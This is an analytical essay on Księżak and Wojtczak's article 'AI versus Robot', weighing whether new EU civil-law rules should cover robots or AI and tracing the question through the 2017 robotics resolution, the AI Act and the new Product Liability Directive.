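# Księżak and Wojtczak's "AI versus Robot": What Should New European Civil Law Regulate?

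## The 2017 resolution on robots and the article that answered it

"AI versus Robot: In Search of a Domain for the New European Civil Law" is a 2020 article by two Polish legal scholars, Paweł Księżak and Sylwia Wojtczak, in the journal *Law, Innovation and Technology* (volume 12, pages 297–317). They ask whether new European civil-law rules should apply to robots or to artificial intelligence (AI), which may or may not have a body, and they choose AI. Civil law, also called private law, governs relations between private parties, including contract, property and compensation for harm. Księżak and Wojtczak write mainly about its continental European form, which descends from Roman law. The "domain" in their title is the class of things to which a set of legal rules applies. For instance, motor vehicles are the domain of compulsory motor insurance, and someone has to decide whether that domain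 includes electric scooters.

On 16 February 2017 the European Parliament adopted a resolution asking for civil-law rules on robotics. The resolution described these robots by a list of features, one of which was a physical body of some kind. In their reply, Księżak and Wojtczak agreed that civil law needed new rules but disagreed with Parliament about what those rules should regulate.

### The authors and their project

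Księżak and Wojtczak both work at the University of Łódź. Księżak is a professor of civil law who also sat on Poland's Supreme Court when the article appeared. Wojtczak is a legal theorist who studies the values behind law, legal language and legal reasoning. In the same year they published a companion piece in Polish, *Prawa Asimova, czyli science fiction jako fundament nowego prawa cywilnego* (Księżak and Wojtczak 2020), on Parliament's odd decision to cite the science-fiction writer Isaac Asimov's laws of robotics among its general principles. There they accepted Parliament's definition of a robot as good enough for the purpose, but in "AI versus Robot" they question whether robots are the right thing to regulate.

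Poland's National Science Centre funded the project under grant 2018/29/B/HS5/00421, with Księżak as principal investigator. The stated aim, in the National Science Centre's project description, *Civil law and artificial intelligence*, was to find out whether civil law is ready for AI, although the applicants were already convinced that it was not and that it required "urgent, very deep changes". They presented the work as a direct response to the task Parliament had set. They also wrote that "speaking of AI the authors also mean robots", so at the outset they did not disagree with Parliament about the domain to be regulated. Their preference for AI over robots came later, "in the course of our research", as Księżak and Wojtczak (2023) wrote of the article in *Toward a Conceptual Network for the Private Law of Artificial Intelligence*.

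### What Parliament asked for, and why it was not law

Parliament's Legal Affairs Committee set up a working group on robotics in 2015. Mady Delvaux, the rapporteur in charge of the text, produced the European Parliament's *Draft Report with recommendations to the Commission on Civil Law Rules* (2016) in May 2016, and the full Parliament voted in February 2017. EU Reporter's *Robots and artificial intelligence* (2017) gives the vote as 396 to 123 with 85 abstentions, but the European Parliament's online summary, *Civil law rules on robotics*, gives it as 451 to 138 with 20 abstentions.

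The European Parliament's resolution, *Civil Law Rules on Robotics* (2017), arose from a worry about liability, the legal duty to compensate for harm. Parliament reasoned roughly that ordinary rules work when a victim can trace the harm to a person who could have foreseen and avoided it. The EU's 1985 directive on defective products helps a victim who can prove the damage, a defect in the product and a causal link between them. But a robot that learns from experience may do something that nobody foresaw, without any manufacturing defect. Parliament concluded that the traditional rules would not establish who had to pay in such cases. It saw a similar gap in contract law, since machines can now choose a counterparty, negotiate terms and conclude the deal.

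So Parliament used Article 225 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union to ask the European Commission, the EU's executive, to propose a directive, which is an EU law that each member state must carry out through national legislation. The Commission as a rule holds the sole right to propose EU legislation. It does not have to follow Parliament's recommendations, as EU Reporter noted at the time, and must only give its reasons if it refuses. Had it agreed, Parliament and the Council, where the national governments sit, would still have had to pass the directive. The resolution of 16 February 2017 therefore gave robot owners no new duties and victims no new claims. The Commission replied that May with a paper announcing initiatives on product liability, product safety, insurance for autonomous cars and research funding, according to the National Law Review.

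The 2017 resolution was not binding, but Księżak and Wojtczak devoted an article to its scope. They held that its importance for future civil law "cannot be overestimated", because directions charted early are hard to change. The resolution's importance is a fair reason to take its definition seriously. The claim that early directions are hard to change looks too pessimistic in retrospect, since from 2020 the EU's own texts moved from robots to "AI systems". That term covers artificial intelligence as a regulated thing, with or without a body, though its exact definition differs from text to text.

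### The five criteria of a smart robot

In paragraph 1 of the resolution, the European Parliament called on the Commission to draft common definitions and gave it five characteristics of a "smart robot" to consider. The annex, which holds the recommended content of the directive, has a slightly different list, and the 2016 draft had another. Parliament did not enact a definition of a robot, or quite propose one.

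| Feature | Draft, May 2016 | Resolution, paragraph 1 | Resolution, annex |
|---|---|---|---|
| Autonomy | Gained through sensors and/or by exchanging data with the environment, and analysing the data | The same | The capacity to gain it in this way |
| Self-learning | Optional | Optional; from experience and interaction | On the list, without the word "optional" |
| Body | A physical support | At least a minor physical support | The form of the physical support |
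| Adaptation | Adapts its behaviour to its environment | The same | The capacity to do so |
| Biological life | No entry | Must be absent | No entry |

Księżak and Wojtczak work from the five criteria in paragraph 1, as does the rest of this account. Self-learning is optional, so a machine that never learns can still be a smart robot. Because of the "and/or", a machine with no sensors can also qualify if it gets its data over a network. Embodiment, meaning a physical body or carrier through which a system acts in the world, is required, although Parliament softened the wording from "a physical support" in the draft to "at least a minor" one in the final text.

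Autonomy generally means a system's capacity to act without step-by-step human control. Parliament defined a robot's autonomy as the ability to make decisions and carry them out in the world around it "independently of external control or influence". It added that this autonomy is purely technological and comes in degrees. The definition appears in the recitals, the lettered reasons that precede the resolution's numbered operative paragraphs.

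The Legal Affairs Committee commissioned the French jurist Nathalie Nevejans to study the draft, and her study, *European Civil Law Rules in Robotics* (2016), records some of the thinking behind these choices. Nevejans thought a common definition of robots was essential but difficult, because scientists had not agreed on one. In the research she relied on, a robot in the broad sense had to be a physical machine that is aware of its surroundings, can act on them and can make decisions. The ability to learn or communicate and a degree of autonomy were optional.

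She tested the draft on two cases. Surgical robots such as the da Vinci mostly work by remote control, with a surgeon making the decisions, so they are robots without being autonomous. Most drones have a pilot on the ground, so they also lack autonomy. Both raise safety questions, which Parliament dealt with elsewhere in the resolution, but neither fits the smart-robot criteria comfortably. The criteria therefore exclude physical machines with too little autonomy, and also autonomous programs without a body, which are the subject of Księżak and Wojtczak's objection.

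Nevejans also objected to some of the wording. She preferred "autonomous robot" to "smart robot" because she worried that "smart" would feed Western fears of artificial creatures and might lead buyers to expect a machine that was smart in the human sense. A 2012 international technical standard and a South Korean statute had, however, used terms similar to "smart robot". She also wanted to remove "or influence" from the definition of autonomy, sensibly arguing that a robot decides on the basis of external stimuli and so is always under external influence. Parliament kept both "smart robot" and "or influence".

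None of this fully explains why Parliament began with robots. One likely source is a study of "cyber-physical systems" that its research service published in June 2016 and that the resolution cites in its opening lines. The European Parliamentary Research Service (2017) describes these as intelligent robotics systems linked to the Internet of Things, or networks of computers, robots and AI that interact with the physical world. Its examples include automated cars, drones and care robots. Anyone who starts from these examples will think of a physical body as part of the problem.

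Księżak and Wojtczak read the restriction to smart robots as deliberate. That is plainly right for the definition but less clear for the resolution as a whole, because the European Parliament repeatedly mentions AI in it. The second recital treats robots, bots and androids as "manifestations of artificial intelligence", and in another Parliament calls for a generally accepted definition of robot *and* AI. Parliament requests legislation on "robotics and AI" in paragraph 51 but a directive on robotics alone in paragraph 65, and the annex refers to the liability "of robots and of artificial intelligence". The recitals also cover machines that make contracts, which need no body. Parliament wanted to deal with more than its definition covered, and the argument of "AI versus Robot" applies most strongly to the definition.

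### What would have followed from being a robot

The choice of domain matters because Parliament wanted a good deal to depend on it, though it was firmer about some proposals than others.

The European Parliament called for a Union-wide register of advanced robots, "where relevant and necessary for specific categories", possibly under a new EU agency for robotics and AI. In the annex it recommended compulsory insurance, which producers might have to take out for the autonomous robots they make, and a fund to compensate victims where there was no insurance. The model was car insurance, which covers the acts and failures of human drivers, but robot insurance would have to take account of everyone in the chain who might be responsible. Parliament did not choose between strict liability, under which the victim proves only the damage and the causal link to the robot's harmful functioning, and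 liability for whoever was best placed to minimise the risk.

Other ideas appear only in paragraph 59, as options for the Commission to explore. Manufacturers, programmers, owners or users who paid into a fund might get limited liability in return. Each robot might have a registration number that anyone dealing with it could use to look up its fund, the contributors' names and the limit of liability for property damage. The last and by far the most famous option was to give the most sophisticated autonomous robots "in the long run" the status of "electronic persons" responsible for making good the damage they cause. This would be a form of legal personality, the ability to hold legal rights and duties. The annex does not include this option, and three paragraphs earlier Parliament had noted that, at least for now, responsibility must lie with a human and not a robot.

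In their companion article, Księżak and Wojtczak describe, for another purpose, an AI without a body that trades on a stock exchange and a robot that cleans a warehouse. If each malfunctioned and caused a stranger a loss, the robot's victim might find a registration number, an insurer and, failing that, a fund under Parliament's scheme. The trading program's victim would have to rely on the ordinary law, with whatever gaps it has, unless the server on which the program runs counts as "at least a minor physical support", a question Parliament did not settle.

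Regulating AI instead of robots also changes the measures involved. In their 2023 book, Księżak and Wojtczak argued that every AI system should be registered. The riskiest or most influential systems would go in a general register and the others in regional, local or industry registers, and any unregistered system would be removed from the market. Their proposal would cover all software that counts as AI, whereas Parliament had asked for a register of some advanced robots. This would be a far larger administrative task, and perhaps an unworkable one.

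### Subject matter and legal subject

Księżak and Wojtczak conclude that "the subject of future legislation should be Artificial Intelligence and not a robot". By "subject" they mean the subject matter of the legislation. A civil lawyer could misread the sentence as a proposal to make AI a legal person, because in civil law a "subject of law" is a human being, a company or anyone else who can own things, owe money and go to court.

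Księżak and Wojtczak argue for their view on legal personality elsewhere and on other grounds. Wojtczak (2021), in *Endowing Artificial Intelligence with legal subjectivity*, treats legal subjectivity and legal personhood as the same thing, a bundle of rights, responsibilities and powers that lawmakers can mostly enlarge or reduce. She rejects sentience and reason as the test for having it, pointing out that people in a coma remain legal subjects and remain somebody's husband or sister. Her test is participation or mere presence in social life. She expects AI to pass it soon, so she thinks some legal subjectivity for AI is inescapable. Księżak and Wojtczak reach the same conclusion in *Artificial Intelligence and Legal Subjectivity*, a chapter of the 2023 book, and want the status limited to areas of activity where the AI's social role justifies it.

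A reader can accept their choice of domain and still reject all of that. Nevejans wanted legal rules about autonomous robots but thought giving them legal personality was a mistake. She argued that a company can act in law only because human beings stand behind it. If a human being also stands behind the robot, making it an electronic person adds complexity and achieves nothing. If nobody does, the law would be treating a machine with no will of its own as an actor. If the aim was to get victims paid, she thought insurance, perhaps with a compensation fund, would work far better.

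## Why the authors chose AI: bodies and autonomy

Księżak and Wojtczak choose AI over robots because they hold that a body makes little difference to a machine's position in private law, while autonomy makes a good deal of difference. They argue that some machines can choose their own way to a goal, and that this does not require a body. But autonomy was already on Parliament's list of criteria, so these claims might justify only removing the body from the list, without replacing "robot" with "AI".

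### The argument in steps

In their 2023 Springer book, Księżak and Wojtczak cite "AI versus Robot" for their choice of AI over robots and for the claim that giving an AI a body, human-shaped or not, does not entitle the body to more rights than the AI has alone. Their account of autonomy comes from a different passage. Together, these statements suggest the argument reconstructed below. Księżak and Wojtczak attribute only its conclusion and a narrower version of step 4, about the machine's own rights, to the article.

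1. New civil law should apply to whatever creates the problem that the old law cannot handle.
2. The problem is that some machines choose how to reach the goals people give them, and so produce results that nobody programmed or could predict.
3. Software does the choosing, whether or not it has a body.
4. Putting the software in a body adds nothing that should change its legal position.
5. Therefore the new law should apply to AI and not to robots.

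The argument depends mostly on step 4, and the book's first defence of that step does little to support it. The authors say the body is unimportant because of a "fundamental assumption" that the law should regulate AI whether or not it has one, which is nearly the conclusion itself. A few pages later they give a better reason, which is that an AI is not conscious.

### What a robot could lose with its body

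Civil law lets people go to court to defend certain non-financial interests, such as health, privacy and a good name, which continental lawyers call personal interests. Księżak and Wojtczak ask which of these an AI might have, and rule out any that depend on having a body or feelings. An AI feels no pain, so a right to health or bodily integrity would protect nothing. If a vandal smashes a robot, only its owner has a claim, for the lost property. The same applies if someone illegally corrupts the code of a program without a body. Even an AI with the legal power to sue could claim only for damage of real economic value.

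The authors compare this with the Swiss Animal Welfare Act, which protects the dignity of animals. They point out that the act concentrates on vertebrates, all of which are probably conscious to some degree. They therefore look for both life and consciousness as the basis for dignity, and having a metal body does not provide either.

Księżak and Wojtczak also refuse AI any right to freedom, free speech, privacy or confidential correspondence. Their reasons are human safety, AI's lack of consciousness and the need to keep AI open to inspection, and these apply equally to a chatbot and a humanoid robot. They would allow AI interests in identity, reputation and the authorship of works, which require an entry in a register and a track record but no body. This fits their test for legal status, which is based on an entity's social role and value. They make one exception, for an AI joined to a living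 human or animal body, which they do not expect soon.

Human feelings about robots complicate this a little. French and Belgian courts have compensated owners for emotional harm when someone killed their pet. Księżak and Wojtczak think similar reasoning might one day let a person stop the owner of a care robot from switching it off. They say the law might protect embodied AI in particular this way, and that people grow attached to robots more often than to other AI. But the right would belong to the human, and it doesn't really require a robot. They also worry about someone resetting an AI that has been helping a suicidal person, and that AI could be an app.

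So the book supports step 4 as far as the machine's own interests go. But Parliament was mainly worried about what people owe each other when a machine does damage. A robot's body may matter very much to a person it injures, even if it has no value to the robot.

### What a body means for the person it injures

In their 2020 companion article on Asimov's laws, Księżak and Wojtczak write that the law has to judge damage from the position of the person who suffers it, whoever or whatever caused it. Their stock-exchange AI makes money at other traders' expense, and their warehouse robot cleans so well that a human cleaner loses the job. The traders and the cleaner are worse off, but they have a claim only if the conduct was unlawful, whether or not the machine has a body.

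This is correct, but the same reasoning would count against a special law for AI, since a loss is also the same size whether a human or a machine causes it. Parliament had to settle who should pay, and bodies have traditionally mattered to that question. The authors themselves mention the strict liability that civil law imposes for motor vehicles and for businesses powered by natural forces. The usual justification is that somebody profits from a source of extra risk to everyone nearby. A heavy robot on a pavement is plainly such a source because of its weight and speed, while a trading program can be dangerous for other reasons.

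Księżak and Wojtczak come close to conceding that physical form matters. They think that if a machine such as a multi-purpose robot or an android combined far-reaching autonomy with great power over the physical world, courts would have to consider fault, as they do with human beings. On the next page they describe, with evident approval, a way of thinking about robots in which physical form hardly matters. They do not explain how to reconcile the two views.

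Perhaps the law could take AI as its domain and still keep special rules for physically dangerous machines, as property law does for land. The 2023 book is compatible with this. Księżak and Wojtczak assume that administrative law will do most of the regulation, and they mention, without objecting, that it already classifies robots by function, with separate rules for drones and medical devices.

### A delivery robot and a phone

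A made-up example may help here. Suppose a company trains a navigation model and sells it in two products. In one, the model steers a small delivery robot along pavements and cycle paths. In the other, it gives cyclists route advice on a phone. The European Parliament's five criteria would apply roughly like this:

| Criterion | Delivery robot | Route advice on a phone |
|---|---|---|
| Autonomy through sensors and/or data exchange | Met, through cameras and traffic data | Met, through location and traffic data |
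| Self-learning (optional) | Depends on the model | The same, since it is the same model |
| At least a minor physical support | Met | Doubtful: a phone is a physical object, but the model cannot move it |
| Adapting behaviour to the environment | Met: it changes its route | Met: it changes its advice |
| No biological life | Met | Met |

Only the physical support can separate the two products, and only if "physical support" means a body through which the model acts. If it means any hardware the model runs on, the phone qualifies and the criterion excludes almost nothing, because all working software runs on hardware. Księżak and Wojtczak make a similar observation in another context when they note that code in a desk drawer may exist but has no influence on anything.

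Suppose the model has learned to favour a short cut across some tram tracks, and nobody at the company foresaw this. The robot takes the short cut, gets stuck, lurches free and knocks down a cyclist, who breaks her wrist. In the other case, the phone directs the cyclist across the same tracks, her wheel catches in the rail and she breaks her wrist. The injury, the flaw and the company are the same. If the reason for compensating her is that the company profited from a product whose choices it could not foresee, that reason applies to both cases.

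Still, a court might treat the cases differently. The phone user could have looked at the tracks and ignored the advice, so she may bear part of the blame for her fall. If she had ridden into a pedestrian, the pedestrian could have sued her, but the robot has no rider to sue. Parliament was worried about this sort of gap, which the robot's motors help to create by letting the model act without a human in between.

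But a trading program creates the same gap without a body, because it can place an order by itself, while a remote-controlled surgical robot creates no such gap, because a human controls it. The case for compensation changes when no human makes the decision that causes the harm, and having a body is an unreliable sign of whether one does. Weight and speed are a separate reason for stricter rules, but that reason applies to lorries as well as robots.

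The European Parliament's own definition of autonomy covers carrying out decisions as well as making them. This makes autonomy a better test than having a body for the distinction Parliament seems to have wanted to draw. The delivery robot meets the test, and so does the trading program if a stock exchange counts as part of the outside world. The phone does not, because the cyclist does the riding.

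### Autonomy without a body

Księżak and Wojtczak describe autonomy a little differently. In the 2023 book, it is the capacity to choose between options for reaching an assigned goal, and so to get a result that no human programmed, predicted or perhaps could have predicted. An AI doesn't have to carry out its choice to meet this definition, so the route adviser on the phone could count as autonomous even though the cyclist does the riding. They want humans to set an AI's general aims but leave it to find the more specific ones, because an AI that needed guidance on everything would be "worthless". They treat this capacity as a practical fact about a machine, not a right it holds.

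Their chapter on copyright gives examples of autonomy without a body. When a photographer uses software to improve a picture, the creative work is the photographer's. When a program composes music in the style of a given composer, the program's share depends on how much of the creative input came from it. When a system generates an endless stream of portraits of people who do not exist, and a human has at most indicated the purpose, the authors regard the AI as the actual creator, though copyright law may not recognise it as the author. None of these answers would change if a robot arm painted the portraits.

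Contracts raise similar questions, even when the AI is software on a server with no body. One question in the project description published by the National Science Centre is whether it is enough to attribute an AI's effects to the person who uses it. Another is how this would work with legal concepts such as representation and good faith.

So step 3 looks sound, and a law confined to robots would miss many of the cases that step 2 describes. The move to "AI" in the conclusion is less secure, because the authors say only that *some* AIs are capable of autonomy. If autonomy creates the problem, the natural domain of the law is autonomous systems. "AI" is too broad for this argument because it also includes simple photo-editing software.

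The authors could reply that autonomy comes in degrees, as Parliament accepted. A law that applied only above a certain level of autonomy would need a threshold, and courts would have trouble measuring whether a machine met it. It might be easier to cover all AI and let the duties grow with autonomy. This is reasonable, but it relies on administrative convenience, whereas the argument so far was about the nature of the machines. A sceptic could add that unpredictable behaviour is not new to civil law, which already has rules on damage by animals. Księżak and Wojtczak list those rules among the possible models for robots.

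### Watches and implants

Księżak later took up a related question in *Artificial Intelligence and the Dawn of Cyborg Law* (2024), where he writes about cyborgs, his term for people who have machines built into their bodies or are in permanent, very close contact with machines. He asks whether a chip in a watch and a chip under the skin really need different rules if they process the same data and perform the same functions.

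Księżak doubts that it is decisive whether a phone is in someone's hand or implanted in it. He thinks the effect on the person's mind should perhaps count for more than the device's location. He also distinguishes passive devices from autonomous ones. A passive device might test a patient's blood and send the results to a computer, while an autonomous one might analyse the results and trigger a dose of medicine. In both comparisons he cares more about what the machine does than about its physical form, as he and Wojtczak did in 2020.

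But Księżak acknowledges that many laws, including those on criminal procedure, explicitly separate what is inside a person from what is outside. One reason is that the police can seize a watch without cutting anyone open. He also concludes that new legal concepts are needed mainly where the technology that modifies the mind is integrated with the body, so his test still depends partly on the body. This does not much weaken the argument about robots. A human body has special protection because it belongs to someone who can suffer, and the 2023 book already makes an exception for AI in living bodies. But it suggests that "bodies do not matter" is too broad a summary of either author's view.

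### Robots, androids and the words for them

Księżak and Wojtczak's distinction between terms and concepts suggests that the dispute is about more than words. A term is a name or label, while a concept is a set of beliefs and postulates about the thing the label names. People who use one term for different concepts talk past each other, and Księżak and Wojtczak think this has happened in the debate over legal personality for AI. They do use "AI" and "robot" interchangeably in the 2023 book, where they think the difference is unimportant.

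Księżak and Wojtczak give two examples from Polish law. The legislature dealt with leasing by adding the English word to the Civil Code next to the traditional Polish word for rental. It dealt with illicit software by keeping the old name of the offence of handling stolen goods and widening the offence, which had covered only tangible things, to include computer programs. Adding new names multiplies the concepts until people cannot understand the law, while giving old names new meanings causes confusion.

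Parliament could have met the objection about bodies by keeping the word "robot" and dropping the requirement of physical support, just as the Polish legislature, in the software example, kept "handling" and dropped the requirement of a tangible thing. Writing "AI" while still requiring a body would not have met the objection. The disagreement is therefore about the concept, and the word matters mainly because most people who hear "robot" will still imagine a physical machine.

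In the Asimov article, Księżak and Wojtczak suggest that Parliament's concept came from fiction and legend. The resolution opens with Frankenstein, Pygmalion, the golem of Prague and the robots of the Czech writer Karel Čapek, and the first of its general principles refers to Asimov's laws. These forbid a robot to harm a human being or humanity, or to allow such harm by doing nothing. A robot must also obey human orders and protect itself, so long as this does not conflict with the higher laws. Because nobody can convert the laws into machine code, Parliament addressed them to designers, producers and operators.

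The authors still consider Asimov's laws nearly useless for civil law. The laws protect humanity, but humanity cannot sue for damages. A general duty to rescue would require a private medical robot to treat everyone who needed it, and many robots, such as a Roomba, could not rescue anyone. In civil law, the ban on harming people becomes the familiar rule against causing damage to others. The laws also leave out companies as victims, and the authors read the ban on harm as mainly about physical safety. This matters to the choice between AI and robots, because a trading program is far more likely to cause a company financial loss than to injure anyone.

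Drawing on Thomas Kuhn's account of scientific revolutions, Księżak and Wojtczak conclude that European culture is still divided between two ways of thinking about robots. In the older "android" paradigm, a robot has a human shape and is a counterpart of a human being. In the newer "neuronal" paradigm, a robot's cognitive abilities matter much more than its physical form. They suspect that the older paradigm, rather than deep reflection, led Parliament to cite Asimov.

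They offer this as speculation, and it is not quite fair to the definition. People who had androids in mind would hardly have required only "at least a minor physical support". A more ordinary explanation for the body requirement is the automated cars and drones in the work of Parliament's research service. The origin of an idea does not show that the idea is wrong, and the example of the trading program is a much better argument against the definition than the reference to Frankenstein.

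The authors also expect the distinction between AI and robots to disappear eventually. If so, lawmakers have a good reason not to base a law on it, though the choice between the two words will also matter less. The definition of AI will still matter, and Księżak and Wojtczak acknowledge that the term is hard to define. They would have lawmakers solve the problem "ad hoc" as they draft each regulation.

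## What EU law chose to regulate after 2020

EU lawmakers have since written a new definition of AI for each new text, much as Księżak and Wojtczak recommended. In the 2023 book, Księżak and Wojtczak observed that this legislation took the same direction as their article. They cited as examples a European Parliament resolution of October 2020 and the European Commission's 2021 draft of the AI Act, the EU's main law on artificial intelligence. They concluded that "the main subject of legislation now is not a robot but AI".

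Księżak and Wojtczak were right about the AI Act, which covers AI with or without a physical body. But the Act mostly sets rules for companies that make or use AI, while "AI versus Robot" was about civil law. In civil law, the Commission's one proposal specifically for AI failed, and the directive that passed applies to products whether or not they contain AI.

### Parliament's two resolutions of October 2020

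On 20 October 2020 Parliament adopted two resolutions asking the Commission to propose new laws. Like the 2017 resolution on robots, neither bound anyone.

The European Parliament passed its resolution *Civil liability regime for artificial intelligence* (2020) by 626 votes to 25, with 40 abstentions. The resolution contained a complete draft regulation on claims against the operators of AI systems. An AI system could be "either software-based or embedded in hardware devices", and the rules would cover harm from any "physical or virtual activity, device or process" that such a system drove. A trading program, a doubtful case under the 2017 criteria, would clearly be an AI system.

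Parliament also changed its account of autonomy. An autonomous system would start from pre-determined instructions "without being limited to such instructions", but would still pursue a given goal within its developer's design choices. Parliament dropped the 2017 requirement of independence from external "influence", which Nevejans had criticised. The new version is close to Księżak and Wojtczak's account of autonomy.

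Whether a system had a body still mattered indirectly. Operators of high-risk systems would be strictly liable, while other operators would be liable only for fault, which courts would presume. The European Parliament tied high risk to the chance of harming people at random, such as those "on a public square or in a neighbouring house", and contrasted them with a hospital patient who has agreed to surgery. A machine moving around a public square is the most obvious case, though software without a body can also harm strangers.

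The list of recoverable harms was also better suited to physical accidents. It covered injury, damage to property and "significant immaterial harm", which had to impair someone's personal interests and cause a verifiable economic loss. A trader who only lost money to a stock-exchange AI would probably have had no claim, even with the physical body removed from the definition.

In the same resolution Parliament conceded that "AI" was a loose term, covering even "simple statistics", and suggested that "automated decision-making" might be less ambiguous. That phrase fits the argument about autonomy better, but Parliament kept "AI" in its draft regulation. Parliament also moved away from Księżak and Wojtczak on legal personality, which it saw no need to give AI systems because harm nearly always results from someone building, deploying or interfering with them.

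The other resolution fits their account less well, and they did not use it as an example. The European Parliament passed its *Framework of ethical aspects of artificial intelligence, robotics and related technologies* (2020) by 559 votes to 44, with 88 abstentions, and kept robotics in the title. The version that the Legal Affairs Committee sent to the full Parliament (European Parliament, 2020) has almost the same definition of AI as the liability text but a separate definition of robotics, as technologies that let reprogrammable machines perform physical tasks traditionally done by people, "including by way of artificial intelligence".

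Because of the word "including", the ethics rules would have covered a factory robot that followed a fixed program and used no AI. They would also have covered a chatbot with no body. Parliament did not have to choose between AI and robots because it could regulate both.

### The AI Act's definition, before and after

The Commission's 2021 draft of the AI Act defined an AI system as software that used certain techniques to produce outputs, such as predictions or decisions, for goals set by humans. The techniques included machine learning, logic- and knowledge-based approaches, and statistical approaches (Pfeifer-Chomiczewska 2022, *Artificial Intelligence and Contractual Liability under Polish Law*). The definition did not mention autonomy, so, read literally, it covered a statistical program that always did what its makers expected.

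This makes the draft odd support for Księżak and Wojtczak, whose argument depends on machines that do unexpected things. The final law, the AI Act (Regulation (EU) 2024/1689), fits their argument better. It entered into force on 1 August 2024 and defines an AI system as "a machine-based system that is designed to operate with varying levels of autonomy". The system must also infer from its input how to produce outputs that can influence "physical or virtual environments".

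| Feature | Smart robot, 2017 | Liability resolution, 2020 | Draft AI Act, 2021 | AI Act in force |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Body | At least a minor physical support | Not necessary | Not necessary | Not necessary, though the system must run on a machine |
| Autonomy | Necessary | "Some degree" necessary | No entry | Necessary, at "varying levels" |
| Learning during use | Optional | No entry | No entry | Optional |
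| Technique | No entry | No entry | Must be on a list | No list in the definition, but the system must be able to infer |
| Biological life | Must be absent | No entry | No entry | No entry |

The "machine-based" requirement is much weaker than the old requirement of a body. According to the European Commission's non-binding *Commission Guidelines on the definition of an artificial intelligence system* (2025), it means that AI systems run on machines, and "machine" can include both hardware and software. The Commission accepts quantum computers, and even biological systems if they can compute. The test therefore no longer includes two of Parliament's 2017 criteria, physical support and the absence of biological life.

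The recital that explains the definition also covers physical embodiment. According to the European Commission's *Recital 12* page, an AI system may stand alone or form part of a product. If it serves a product, it may be physically built into it ("embedded") or work from elsewhere ("non-embedded"). A robot whose navigation software runs on a distant server is therefore no harder to classify than one that runs the software on board.

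Autonomy is now a necessary condition, but an easy one to meet. The European Commission excludes systems that work only under full manual control. A program that waits for a person's input still counts as autonomous if it then produces a recommendation by itself. The requirement that a system be able to infer narrows the definition more, because it excludes software that only follows rules written by people. Simple photo-editing software would probably fall outside the AI Act for this reason, which partly answers the objection that "AI" is too broad a domain.

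The definition is still much broader than the problem Księżak and Wojtczak describe. The Commission's examples of AI systems include spam filters and early medical expert systems, which drew conclusions from knowledge that human specialists had encoded. An expert system of this kind may be wrong, but its output need not surprise anybody who knows its rules. In the AI Act, autonomy means only some independence from human intervention, so a system can be autonomous even if its results are predictable.

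A law on market safety can perhaps define AI broadly, because most of its duties apply only to some AI systems. The AI Act's heaviest duties apply to "high-risk" systems, and the EU has postponed those duties to December 2027 for listed uses and August 2028 for AI in regulated products. Księżak and Wojtczak wanted a register for every AI system. The AI Act's public database covers only certain systems, and in 2026 lawmakers reduced the information that some providers must enter.

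### Liability goes back to products

The AI Act does not settle who must compensate an injured person. On 28 September 2022 the Commission proposed two directives on that question, one on fault-based liability and one on strict liability. Księżak and Wojtczak noted at the time that the proposals only partly met Parliament's 2017 requests.

The AI Liability Directive, the fault-based proposal, would have covered AI systems whether or not they had a physical body. It would have kept national fault rules but made them easier to use. A court could have ordered a company to disclose evidence about a high-risk system. In some cases, it could also have presumed that the defendant's fault led to the AI output that caused the harm.

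In February 2025 the Commission announced that it would withdraw the proposed AI Liability Directive because it saw no prospect of agreement between the member states and Parliament, and it did so later that year. The EU therefore has no general civil-liability law specifically for AI. For a claim about the domain of *civil* law, this matters more than the wording of the AI Act.

The strict-liability proposal became Directive (EU) 2024/2853, the new Product Liability Directive. It replaces the 1985 directive and applies to products that companies place on the market after 9 December 2026, which is also the deadline for member states to write it into national law. Products already on the market by then stay under the old rules, so courts will apply both sets for years.

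The new directive covers products, defined as any movable thing, electricity, raw materials, digital manufacturing files and software. In 2020, Parliament had asked the Commission to clarify whether digital content and services could be products. Under the new directive, software is a product whether it comes inside a device or over a network. The directive does not apply to free and open-source software supplied outside a commercial activity.

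The new product liability directive answers the objection about bodies without making AI its subject. It applies whether or not software is autonomous or able to learn, so an injured person does not have to prove that the software is autonomous or that it is AI. The claimant must still prove damage, a defect and causation, as under the 1985 directive, but a court may now presume a defect or causation when technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult. Autonomy and learning can still affect the outcome of a case. For example, when judging whether a product was defective, the court must take account of any ability to keep learning after its release.

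Księżak and Wojtczak could fairly count the inclusion of software as a success for their view of bodies, but less so for their view of AI, because lawmakers widened an old legal category instead of creating a new one for intelligent machines. The Polish legislature had done much the same with the offence of handling stolen goods.

The product directive still focuses heavily on physical harm. Only human beings can claim, and only for death, injury (including medically recognised psychological harm), damage to property, or the loss or corruption of data. It excludes property and data used only for work. The trader who loses money to a stock-exchange AI cannot claim under this directive and must seek compensation under contract, financial regulation or national liability law.

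### Machines with moving parts

One branch of EU law still starts from physical things. The Machinery Regulation, *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230* (2023), is due to replace an older directive in January 2027. It defines machinery broadly as an assembly of linked parts, at least one of which moves, with a drive system that does not rely directly on human or animal effort. Software can count as a safety component, but only of something the regulation covers. The regulation is safety law, like the AI Act, and does not decide who pays for an injury.

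Until 2026, high-risk AI in machinery was due to come under both the Machinery Regulation and the AI Act. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*, adopted in July 2026 and better known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, kept the AI Act's definition of an AI system but moved machinery to the group of products to which most of the act does not apply directly. The Commission must instead add requirements for high-risk AI to the Machinery Regulation, and these must apply by 2 August 2028.

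The European Union cited the risk of overlapping rules and the "specific nature of machinery" as reasons for the change. *Digital Omnibus on AI*, a summary by KAN, a German occupational safety and standards body, describes the change as a late amendment that remained contentious for a long time.

This is a small move back towards regulating by physical form. Machinery law now mainly governs high-risk AI that controls a machine, while the AI Act governs high-risk uses such as credit scoring. But the new machinery requirements must reflect the corresponding parts of the AI Act and provide a consistent level of protection.

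### The delivery robot and the phone under these rules

The navigation model from the earlier example is an AI system under the AI Act, whether it runs in the delivery robot or on the cyclist's phone. In both cases it infers routes from data, works without full manual control and produces outputs that affect the world.

The safety rules then differ for the two products. The robot has motors and moving parts, so it would normally be machinery. Its navigation model could be a safety component, because a failure could endanger passers-by. If the robot also needs an independent safety assessment, the AI would count as high-risk and come under the new machinery requirements from August 2028. The route adviser is unlikely to be high-risk. A phone is not machinery, and the EU clarified in the 2026 amendment that AI intended solely to assist users does not perform a safety function.

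The law treats the two products more similarly when it comes to compensation. If the company launches both after 9 December 2026, the cyclist can bring a product-liability claim for her broken wrist in either case. She does not have to show that anyone at the company could have foreseen the model's bias toward tram tracks.

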